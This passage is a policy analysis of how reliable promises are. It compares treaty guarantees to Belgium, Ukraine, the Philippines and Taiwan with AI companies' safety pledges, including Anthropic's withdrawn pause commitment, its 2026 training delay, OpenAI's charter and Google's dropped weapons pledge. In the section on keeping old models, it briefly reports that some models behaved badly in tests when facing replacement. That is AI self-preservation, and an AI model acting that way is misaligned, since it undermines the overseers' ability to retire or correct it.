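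These statements settled where the treaty applies, so the argument moved to what counts as an armed attack. Chinese ships block and ram Philippine vessels and fire water cannon at them, but stop short of shooting. After Chinese ships collided with two Philippine vessels in October 2023, the United States repeated that it would defend the Philippines (Gomez, 2023, *US warns it will defend Philippines after Chinese vessels incidents*). In June 2024 Chinese coast guard personnel with knives and axes boarded Philippine navy boats, and a sailor lost a thumb. Manila called this deliberate and illegal but decided it was not an armed attack. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr had suggested a few weeks earlier that the wilful killing of a Filipino would come very close to an act of war.

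The two governments entitled to decide whether the trigger has occurred think it has not. Both have had reason to set a high threshold, since neither wants a war, and China has had reason to keep its actions just below it. A developer's safety threshold could lead to the same behaviour if everyone who checks whether it has been crossed would prefer that it not be.

Washington now renews the promise repeatedly. The State Department did so for the treaty's 75th anniversary (Daily Tribune, *US reaffirms ‘ironclad’ PH alliance at 75 years*, 2026) and again in November (Oliquino, *US reaffirms ‘ironclad’ defense commitment to Philippines amid China tensions*, 2026). Another repetition adds little, but its absence after an incident would alarm Manila. *US ‘joint defense’ cannot deliver resilience for the Philippines* (2026), published in China's state-run Global Times, calls the treaty a "bad check"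 that Washington won't honour if doing so stops serving its interests. The writer has an obvious motive for persuading Filipinos of this, but Hardinge made roughly the same prediction about Belgium.

### The Six Assurances to Taiwan

The United States ended formal relations with Taiwan in 1979, when it recognised the government in Beijing. The Taiwan Relations Act, passed that year, requires the United States to make defensive weapons available to the island but does not commit it to fight. In 1982 the Reagan administration negotiated a joint communiqué with Beijing that stated an intention to reduce arms sales to Taiwan gradually. To calm Taiwan, an American envoy privately gave its president six assurances about the communiqué that July. The United States had not agreed to set a date for ending arms sales, to consult Beijing about them or to revise the Taiwan Relations Act. It had not changed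 its position on sovereignty over the island, and it would not mediate between the two sides or press Taiwan to negotiate.

Most of these assurances are statements about what American negotiators had done by the summer of 1982. AP's *Trump weighs Taiwan arms package after summit aimed at steadying US-China ties* (2026) quotes the second as saying that the United States "did not agree to consult" Beijing on arms sales. Read strictly, this remains true whatever a later president does, but Taiwan and many American politicians have long read it as a promise not to consult. Subramanian and Woodhouse's *Trump to decide soon on Taiwan arms sale, noncommittal to Xi* paraphrases it as an explicit statement that the United States *would* not consult, which shows how easily a statement about past negotiations can be taken as a promise about future conduct.

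The assurances lasted because people kept restating them. In 2016 the House and Senate each passed a resolution calling them and the Taiwan Relations Act cornerstones of relations with Taiwan. The resolutions have no legal force, and Congress took their wording from 1982 testimony that was closer to "we did not agree" than to "we will not". Successive administrations have listed the assurances beside the 1979 law and the communiqués with Beijing when they describe their policy. The State Department published the original cables in 2020. By then Taiwan had become a democracy, and China had become strong enough to threaten an invasion.

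The assurances were tested in May 2026, when Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing. Trump said afterwards that they had "talked a lot" about a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan, and that he had made no commitment either way. When a reporter asked about the assurances, he replied that 1982 was "a long way" away, Subramanian and Woodhouse report. Mint's *Taiwan says US' commitment for island unchanged* also quotes him calling the package "a very good negotiating chip". Analysts told AP that the discussion may have violated the second assurance.

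His officials disagreed. In June Michael DeSombre, the senior American diplomat for East Asia, told a congressional committee that Beijing constantly raises arms sales and that discussing them was "not in any way a deviation from the Six Assurances". Sim (2026), in *Trump backs ‘Six Assurances’ to Taiwan but no arms sale timeline*, reports that DeSombre gave no date for approving the package. He has a point, because listening to a complaint doesn't necessarily mean consulting the person who makes it. But the assurance was meant to keep Beijing from having a say in what Taiwan can buy, and calling the sale a negotiating chip suggests that Beijing can get a say if it offers enough in return.

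In the summer of 1982, the United States promised China in a joint statement that it would reduce arms sales to Taiwan, and told Taiwan that it had agreed no end date for them. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, *China's Xi expected to press Trump to halt Taiwan arms sales* (Hunnicutt, Lee and Blanchard, 2026) reported that he was likely to invoke the joint statement. The United States can argue that the two assurances are consistent, and Reagan recorded privately that any reduction would depend on China remaining peaceful. Still, China and Taiwan can each cite what they were told to accuse the United States of bad faith.

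After the September summit, the administration renewed the assurances. The American ambassador to China, David Perdue, wrote that the United States still supported them and that Trump had repeatedly told Xi so, according to VOA's *Taiwan envoy sees no shift in US policy after Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Taiwan's envoy in Washington, Alexander Yui, also said that nothing had changed, and pointed to the arrival of Taiwan's first two new F-16 fighters. Taiwan has reason to say this whether or not it is confident, because open doubt could invite pressure from Beijing. The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s envoy prods Trump administration on stalled arms sale* quotes Yui hoping that the arms sale process could go a little faster, and describes Trump's dealings with Xi over Taiwan as at odds with longstanding American practice.

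The two presidents met for a third time in November. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* reports that, according to Beijing, Trump said the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. This is the usual American wording, and it is weaker than the "opposes" that China wants. Trump had still not approved the $14 billion package, and Fakti's *Expert* cites an American analyst who expected no announcement for at least another month.

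At the end of 2026 the assurances officially remain in force, but President Trump, who decides on arms sales, has treated at least one of them as open to bargaining. He approved a record $11 billion package in December 2025, which is better evidence of support than any of the statements. Still, a recipient should give more weight to how the president handles the next sale than to a renewal by an assistant secretary or an ambassador.

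### Wording, renewal, interest and forces

The table treats promisors separately, because several of these documents contained more than one party's promise.

| Promisor and recipient | What it promised | Latest notable renewal before the test | Its own interest | Its forces in place | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain to Belgium | A guarantee, with no action specified | Treaties of 1870 | Favoured keeping it | None | Kept in 1914 |
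| Britain to Luxembourg | A "collective" guarantee | None | Slight | None | Not acted on |
| Germany to Belgium | The same guarantee as Britain | Statement of 1913 | Favoured breaking it | None | Broken in 1914 |
| Russia to Ukraine | Not to use force | Joint statement of 2009 | Favoured breaking it, as its leaders saw it | A fleet based in Crimea | Broken in 2014 and 2022 |
| United States and Britain to Ukraine | To consult and go to the Security Council | Joint statement of 2009 (United States only) | Mixed | None | Kept as written, though Ukraine expected more |
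| United States to the Philippines | To act by its constitutional processes | Several a year | Mostly favours keeping it | Rotating forces | Trigger has not occurred |
| United States to Taiwan | Mostly that it had not agreed to certain things | Policy statements before May 2026 | Mixed | No permanent force | Disputed since May 2026 |

Wording mattered most when a state wanted to avoid or limit an obligation. Britain used the word "collective" to avoid defending Luxembourg, and the United States used "assurances" to limit in advance what it would have to do for Ukraine. Clear wording did not stop Germany or Russia from breaking their promises. Russia invaded Ukraine even though its promise not to use force was among the plainest in the table.

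The two governments that broke their promises outright had renewed them not long before. Jagow renewed Germany's promise 16 months before it invaded Belgium. The joint statement of 2009 renewed Russia's a little over four years before it seized Crimea, so a recipient who merely counted renewals would have trusted Russia in 2010. Neither renewal placed a burden on the government or committed it to a specific act. Gladstone's treaties of 1870 did both, and the American guidelines of 2023 did so to a lesser degree by naming coast guards and the South China Sea. This fits the earlier reasoning that a renewal is informative only if an insincere promisor would have avoided it.

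Interest fits the results best, though it is also the easiest factor to infer after the fact. Historians know that Britain fought for Belgium, so they can easily find reasons why it wanted to. This objection doesn't apply to Hardinge and Kuchma, who made their predictions beforehand. American interests in Taiwan are harder to determine, since a president may care about the island's chip factories and also want a trade deal with China.

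Stationing troops in another country can make a promise to defend it more credible, but it can also make a promise not to attack it easier to break. American troops on rotation in the Philippines make it more likely that an attack there would also involve Americans, and Zelensky wants foreign soldiers in Ukraine for the same reason. But Russia's fleet was in Crimea under a lease, which gave Russia troops and bases there before it seized the peninsula. Similarly, an AI developer's promise not to train a dangerous model might be safer if the developer doesn't already have the chips to train one.

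Four cases are too few to separate these influences. Suppose all four promises had been tested, with two kept and two broken, and some factor was present in two of the cases. Even if that factor had no effect, it would have a one in six chance of matching the kept promises perfectly. With four such factors, all unrelated, the chance that at least one matches perfectly is $1-(5/6)^4$, or about 52 per cent. The actual factors are also related. The United States often renews its promise to the Philippines and stations forces there because it wants to limit China's power in the region, so nobody can observe what the renewals would achieve alone.

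The cases are also famous, mainly because a war followed or seems likely, so they are not a random sample, and neither are the alliances that wars tested. No one can observe what a promise prevented. France and Prussia may have stayed out of Belgium in 1870 because of Gladstone's treaties, or because neither needed to go through it. If China never fires on a Philippine ship, the American treaty may have deterred it, or China may have preferred to use water cannon anyway.

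## What became of AI developers' assurances

AI developers' promises are much more recent than these treaties, but some have already met the same problems. The administration that received one set of promises has left office, and two companies have withdrawn promises that became harder to keep as competition grew.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, gave the Biden administration eight voluntary commitments. Eight more joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies said they would attack their own models before release to look for dangerous behaviour, share information about risks, help people recognise AI-generated pictures and sound, and protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

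Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the sixteen companies had kept their commitments. They broke the commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and gave a company a 1 on an indicator if its own published documents showed that it had done what the phrase required, and a 0 otherwise. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only about five months before evidence collection ended at the end of 2024.

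The companies scored worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, so the other five averaged a little over half.

These scores measure what companies published, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. A company might guard its weights well and score zero because it doesn't want thieves to learn about its defences, so the study's lowest score, for weight security, may also be its least informative. A company could also score well by publishing a good description of a programme that barely functions. Wang and colleagues add that some signatories largely don't develop models, so a promise to protect weights barely applies to them.

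The 53 per cent is therefore not comparable with the two-thirds of alliance promises that states kept, since historians usually know whether a state sent its army. A high score also does not show that the promise made any difference. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and they would probably have tested their models for dangerous behaviour anyway.

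The commitments are loosely worded. Companies "intend" to follow them until regulations cover the same issues, and on Owens's account, stating an intention requires little more than being honest about it and giving warning if it changes. Nobody is responsible for deciding when regulations cover the same issues, so a company could argue that California's law has already ended some of its obligations. The July text also applies only to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier". If "current" means July 2023, as the list of examples beside it suggests, the commitments cover every leading model since. If it means the day of release, they don't apply to a company slightly behind the leader. In September 2023, the White House changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model.

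### Who can still call on them

Donald Trump rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI on the day he took office in January 2025, but nobody withdrew the companies' commitments. It isn't obvious who can now insist on them.

If the companies made their promises to the presidency, Trump inherited the right to hold them to those promises or release them, much as a new government inherits its predecessor's treaties. He has little reason to revive Biden's bargain, especially since he obtained his own in the White House Accord. If the companies made their promises to the public, anyone may complain about a breach, but nobody can release the companies. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could perhaps act against a company that kept advertising a commitment it had stopped following, but a company could avoid that risk by no longer mentioning the commitment.

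So far, outsiders with no authority have done the most to hold the companies to these promises. In March 2025 the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had removed a reference to the commitments from its website. When journalists asked about it, Anthropic replied that it still stood by them. The removal may have been ordinary tidying, but because someone noticed it, a simple inquiry was enough to get the company to reaffirm the commitments.

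Some of those who gave assurances have also changed. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the chief executive of Inflection, one of the first seven signatories, along with most of his staff. Inflection still exists and is still a signatory, but most of the people who worked there when it gave the assurance have left.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a full policy on when it would stop scaling its models. Version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous they could be and listed the protections each level required. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" or delay releasing new models if its ability to build models outran its ability to protect them.

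Anthropic's commitment to pause is worded more strongly than the White House text. It uses the word "commit," which makes it a promise, its trigger refers to tests the company had begun to describe, and it has no end date. Anthropic also made the promise directly to at least one outside party, the British government. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's response to the government's call for such policies, described the commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable part of its policy.

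Anthropic measured a model's danger against a world without other companies' models, to avoid what it called a "race to the bottom". It explained in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from another developer's model would not make the same risk acceptable in its own. The policy allowed Anthropic to loosen the restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0, in October 2024, widened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other leading developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards.

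Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but it narrowed the protection required against theft by insiders. It took effect eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model the company put under a stricter safety level.

Version 3.0 removed the pledge itself on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep the risk of catastrophe low. Most of the demanding protections are on the industry list, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. New safety roadmaps set goals that are "not hard commitments", and Anthropic will publicly grade itself on them. It also promised to publish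 a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and to follow the industry list if it could be confident that other relevant developers were doing so.

Anthropic explained the change by arguing that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company pauses while others continue, it said, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen, so it was withdrawing the pledge before anyone had publicly invoked it.

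The argument about rivals may be right, and a promise that makes the world more dangerous is a bad one to keep. But the argument would be a weak reason for release from the promise under the law of treaties, because Anthropic foresaw in a 2023 footnote that less careful companies might build dangerous models. The cost of stopping had changed much more. Investors valued the company at about $4 billion in 2023 and about $380 billion in the month it dropped the pledge.

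Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might if other developers didn't hold to similar commitments, but he conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was committing itself irrevocably. The warning was much narrower in 2023 than in 2024, and someone who read only the first version had little reason to expect the change.

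Anthropic has continued to revise the policy, reaching version 3.4 by July 2026. Some changes strengthened it. According to Anthropic's list of updates, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic added this check after removing the policy's firmest rule on how the company must act.

### The case against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that suited it. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The first signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Oliver Hart, who won a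 Nobel prize for his work on contracts that cannot cover every contingency. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that led the campaign, reported in *AISN #86* that the statement had more than 1,000 signatures by late November.

The removal of the pause pledge is the best evidence for the accusation. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the signatories have questioned the removal. It adds that the Center for AI Safety also accuses Anthropic of trying to weaken bills in California and New York while publicly favouring stronger oversight. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, argued that a company can't convincingly present itself as safe while weakening its earlier commitments, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026).

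"Quietly" is not a fair description of the February revision, which Anthropic announced and explained at length. It better describes the narrowing of insider protections in 2025. Some signatories, such as Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the rival developer xAI, also have interests of their own. The signatories include people who want AI to advance faster and people who want it to stop, so they can't all be objecting to the loss of a promise to pause. Their shared complaint is that Anthropic kept benefiting from a reputation after giving up one of the promises that had earned it.

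That complaint has some merit, although the same people ran Anthropic before and after the change, and anyone could read both versions of the policy. Nine months after dropping the pledge, the company made the largest share offering on record, so investors don't seem to have punished it.

### The delay of November 2026

Eleven days after the listing, Anthropic announced restraint much like what the old pledge would have required. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law to slow AI development and described steps the company had taken on its own.

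The main assurance concerned pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Anthropic decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it had at the time, so it moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's statement, in which he adds that no incident prompted the decision.

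Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the software that detects misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of one model. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) treats the two measures as one, but the pause in general release has no fixed length in the passages it quotes. Anthropic's existing products stayed on sale, and Scripps News notes that the company had continued to release new models in recent months.

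As a third measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company calls this an experiment. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

#### How much the measures cost

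Amodei calls the six-week delay in pretraining "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a forecasting model to estimate that it would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks the model somewhat understates the effect. He also estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, compared with about two months for the proposed legal minimum. These figures depend on a speculative model, but the ranking seems plausible. The six-week delay that made the headlines probably restrains Anthropic less than the 14-day wait, which the company calls an experiment.

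Moving staff may be better evidence of sincerity than writing an essay, because an insincere company would be more reluctant to do it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had already shifted dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Nolan also reports that the shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on a technology blog, points out that a major stock index was adding the company that day, which may explain part of the rise. Still, investors didn't treat the delay as a serious loss.

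#### Whether anyone can check

*Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. A reader of StanislavKrym's post similarly suggests that Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be spending the time on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replies that an employee would probably expose a false claim made so publicly.

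The one piece of firmer evidence is Anthropic's October share prospectus, in which the company had already told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month. Anthropic could face legal claims if that statement were false. Even *Same Song, New Ticker* accepts that the company rescheduled something. The waiting period is harder to check because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt. Evaluators working inside the company could in principle examine both the delay and the waiting period.

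#### A renewal or a new policy

By late October, Anthropic had judged that its safeguards fell short of the standard it wanted for its next models and had decided to hold back training. It had promised in 2023 to do almost exactly that, but had released itself from the promise months before it acted. Its decision therefore shows what its managers were willing to do then, without establishing what they will be obliged to do next time. Amodei called the measures voluntary first steps that "we hope to formalize over time". That is a statement of intention, so a recipient who wanted to rely on the measures in 2030 would have no commitment to cite.

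The essay does contain one sentence that looks like a standing assurance. Amodei calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", gives as one reason his belief that it is possible to build AI safely, and adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise has no end date and doesn't depend on what rivals do, but it applies only if the company's managers change their minds. Under the 2023 pledge, a failed test could in theory have forced the company to stop while they remained optimistic. Now they would first have to stop believing that AI can be built safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks the company would realise it was wrong and then stop. People whose careers and fortunes rest on a belief are usually slow to give it up, so of the steps needed to keep this promise,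 noticing the error is the least likely to happen.

Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, thinks Anthropic's position is rational. He argues that a careful company shouldn't stop alone if AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well when that company leads and only 60 per cent when someone else does. The arithmetic is right, but every developer can believe it is the careful one. A promise to stop was useful to outsiders because it didn't depend on the developer's opinion of itself.

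The delay should still raise a recipient's confidence a little. Suppose she had thought there was a 40 per cent chance that Anthropic's managers would abandon a valuable model if its safeguards failed. Such managers would very likely accept a six-week delay, say nine times in ten. Managers who would never abandon the model might accept the delay six times in ten, since the company was about to list its shares and had reason to look careful. Her estimate should rise from 40 to 50 per cent. She would learn far more from a year's delay that let a rival overtake the company.

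### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI gave one of the industry's oldest and most unusual assurances in its charter of April 2018. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. The charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI made the promise because it worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety.

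OpenAI's charter uses the word "commit" for its promise to help a rival, which would be an enormous sacrifice, but it leaves almost everything else open. OpenAI alone seems to be responsible for judging whether a rival is safety-conscious or close to success. The promise also applies only if the rival is close to building AGI before OpenAI does. If the two companies are level, which is when they are most likely to race, OpenAI can say that it expects to arrive first and owes nothing. The rival would have to be clearly ahead, and by then it might not need the help.

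No public evidence suggests that OpenAI has ever treated the condition as met. It came closest to joining forces with a competitor in November 2023. After dismissing Sam Altman, its board asked Amodei about merging with Anthropic, according to reports at the time, and he declined. It isn't known whether the directors had the charter in mind. Within days, Altman was back and three of the four directors who dismissed him had lost their seats.

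The clause is best classed as untested, although someone interpreting it by its purpose could argue that it already applies. OpenAI wrote it to prevent a late race between a few leading developers, and by the end of 2026 the heads of two of them were publicly asking for help in slowing such a race. On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI made a newer promise, declaring that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other developers to make the same commitment. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, the declaration contains no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body. The charter still lacks all three after eight years.

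### Google's promise about weapons

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage. That June, under pressure from these protests, the company published AI principles that listed uses it "will not" pursue. These included weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help someone do so.

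Unlike the other promises here, this one faced some early tests. Google let the Maven contract expire. In October 2018 it withdrew from bidding for a military computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles, though it also lacked some of the security certificates it needed. Later cases were less clear. From 2021 Google supplied computing services to the Israeli government, and employees complained that the military could use them. Google answered that the contract wasn't aimed at weapons. That may well be correct on a strict reading of "principal purpose", but the employees read the phrase differently, and some lost their jobs after protesting.

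On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole list of prohibited uses from its principles. In a post that day, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, two senior Google executives, described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. The new principles refer to human oversight and international law. The executives didn't mention that Google had removed its promise about weapons, and most people learned of the change from journalists who had compared the old page with the new one.

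This revision was barely open, because Google published a new text without naming the promise it was withdrawing and left readers to find what was missing. Google had given some warning in 2018, when it said it was willing to adapt its approach as it learned. Employees who had stayed because of the promise could at least leave once they heard about the change.

Sundar Pichai was Google's chief executive both when it made this promise and when it dropped it, and Amodei led Anthropic in both 2023 and 2026, so a change of chief executive explains neither withdrawal. Both withdrawals look much more like the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described. Both companies also cited competition.

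### Anthropic's promise to keep its old models

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of those it uses heavily inside the company, "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". Its reasons were that some users grow attached to a model, that researchers may want to study old models, that some models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, and that models might have interests worth protecting.

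Anthropic explicitly limited its promise to keep its models' weights to the lifetime of the company. The limit is sensible, since a company that has closed can't look after anything. But it also means that the promise could end in a merger or bankruptcy, just when the weights pass to someone with no attachment to them. In January 2026, within three months of making the promise, Anthropic restated it in the document it calls Claude's constitution. It added that it would try to keep the weights even after the company had gone, but made an exception for extreme cases such as a legal requirement.

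Anthropic has to keep this assurance every day, not only when some rare event occurs, and as far as anyone outside the company knows, it has. This is weak evidence of character, because storing a model's weights costs so little. If the weights filled ten terabytes and secure storage cost $100 per terabyte a month, the bill would be $12,000 a year, which almost any developer would pay to avoid the embarrassment of breaking its word.

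The greater danger is that Anthropic will accidentally lose a model. Over thirty years it will move its data many times, and one engineer clearing out old files could delete a model for good. Nobody outside the company would notice until someone asked for it. Anthropic could guard against this by publishing a fingerprint of each set of weights, a short code calculated from the files, and letting an auditor check every year that the files still produce it. The check would reveal nothing about how the model works.

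### How the five promises stand

| Assurance | Key words | Who judges | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | "intend" | Nobody named | Never withdrawn; kept in part, judging by published evidence |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 | "commit to pause" | Anthropic | Revised openly in February 2026, before any public test |
| OpenAI's promise to assist a rival, 2018 | "commit to stop competing" | OpenAI, in effect | Untested |
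| Google's promise about weapons, 2018 | "will not" | Google | Kept at first, later disputed, revised openly in 2025 |
| Anthropic's promise to keep weights, 2025 | "committing to preserving" | Anthropic | Apparently kept, at little cost |

None of the five is a clear breach or a known lapse. Lapses are hard to see from outside, and some of the zeros in Wang and colleagues' study may be lapses, because a company that forgot a commitment looks the same there as one that kept it privately. The absence of clear breaches is also less reassuring than it looks, because a company may be able to rewrite a promise instead of breaking it.

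Strong wording doesn't predict whether a promise will last. The two promises that companies withdrew used "commit" and "will not", while the weakly worded White House text is still nominally in force, perhaps because it demands too little for anyone to bother withdrawing it.

### Whether open revision is good enough

Many people who follow AI policy think that Anthropic, given its situation, did better to revise its commitments openly in February 2026 than to keep ones it wouldn't follow. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, takes a similar view in its commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, preferring honesty about a company's constraints to commitments that the company won't follow. A regulator who knows that a promise has been dropped can start work on a law instead of relying on the promise. Punishing companies for admitting a change would also teach them to hide it. But GovAI worries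 that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. Eleven companies had adopted similar frameworks since 2023, so Anthropic's change could spread.

The objection is that a promise the developer can revise at will was never an assurance. Recipients need a promise for times when the developer would rather not keep it, which is also when the developer will want to revise it.

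Suppose that when safeguards fall short, a developer would prefer to continue in 70 per cent of cases, and that it foresees the problem early enough to rewrite its policy in 80 per cent. If the two are independent, it will stop willingly in 30 per cent of cases and revise its promise in 56 per cent. It will have to choose between stopping against its wishes and breaking its promise in only the remaining 14 per cent. Someone who counted breaches would find them in at most 14 per cent of cases and might call the developer reliable, even though it may stop in as few as 30 per cent of the cases where it had promised to.

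Such promises have some value despite this objection. Anthropic couldn't drop its pledge on a whim, because the policy required its board to approve changes and the company to publish them. It had to give reasons, which critics could attack, and its own staff would have known if it had ignored the text. In 2023 it at least stated a sincere intention and accepted a duty to announce any change, which it fulfilled. But it had used the language of commitment and had told a government that the pause was perhaps the most notable thing in the policy, so recipients were entitled to think they had been given more than that.

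State laws may not close this gap. California can fine a developer that breaks its published safety framework, but Anthropic, as Mowshowitz points out, wrote a separate document to satisfy that law and kept its scaling policy alongside it. To know whether a promise binds the company, a regulator has to check which of the two documents contains it.

An open revision is also more useful to recipients if they hear of it before it takes effect. Anthropic announced Version 3.0 on the day it took effect, and Google explained its new principles on the day it removed the old list. A rival that had slowed down or a government that had delayed a bill in reliance on the earlier assurances would have had an explanation but no time to prepare.
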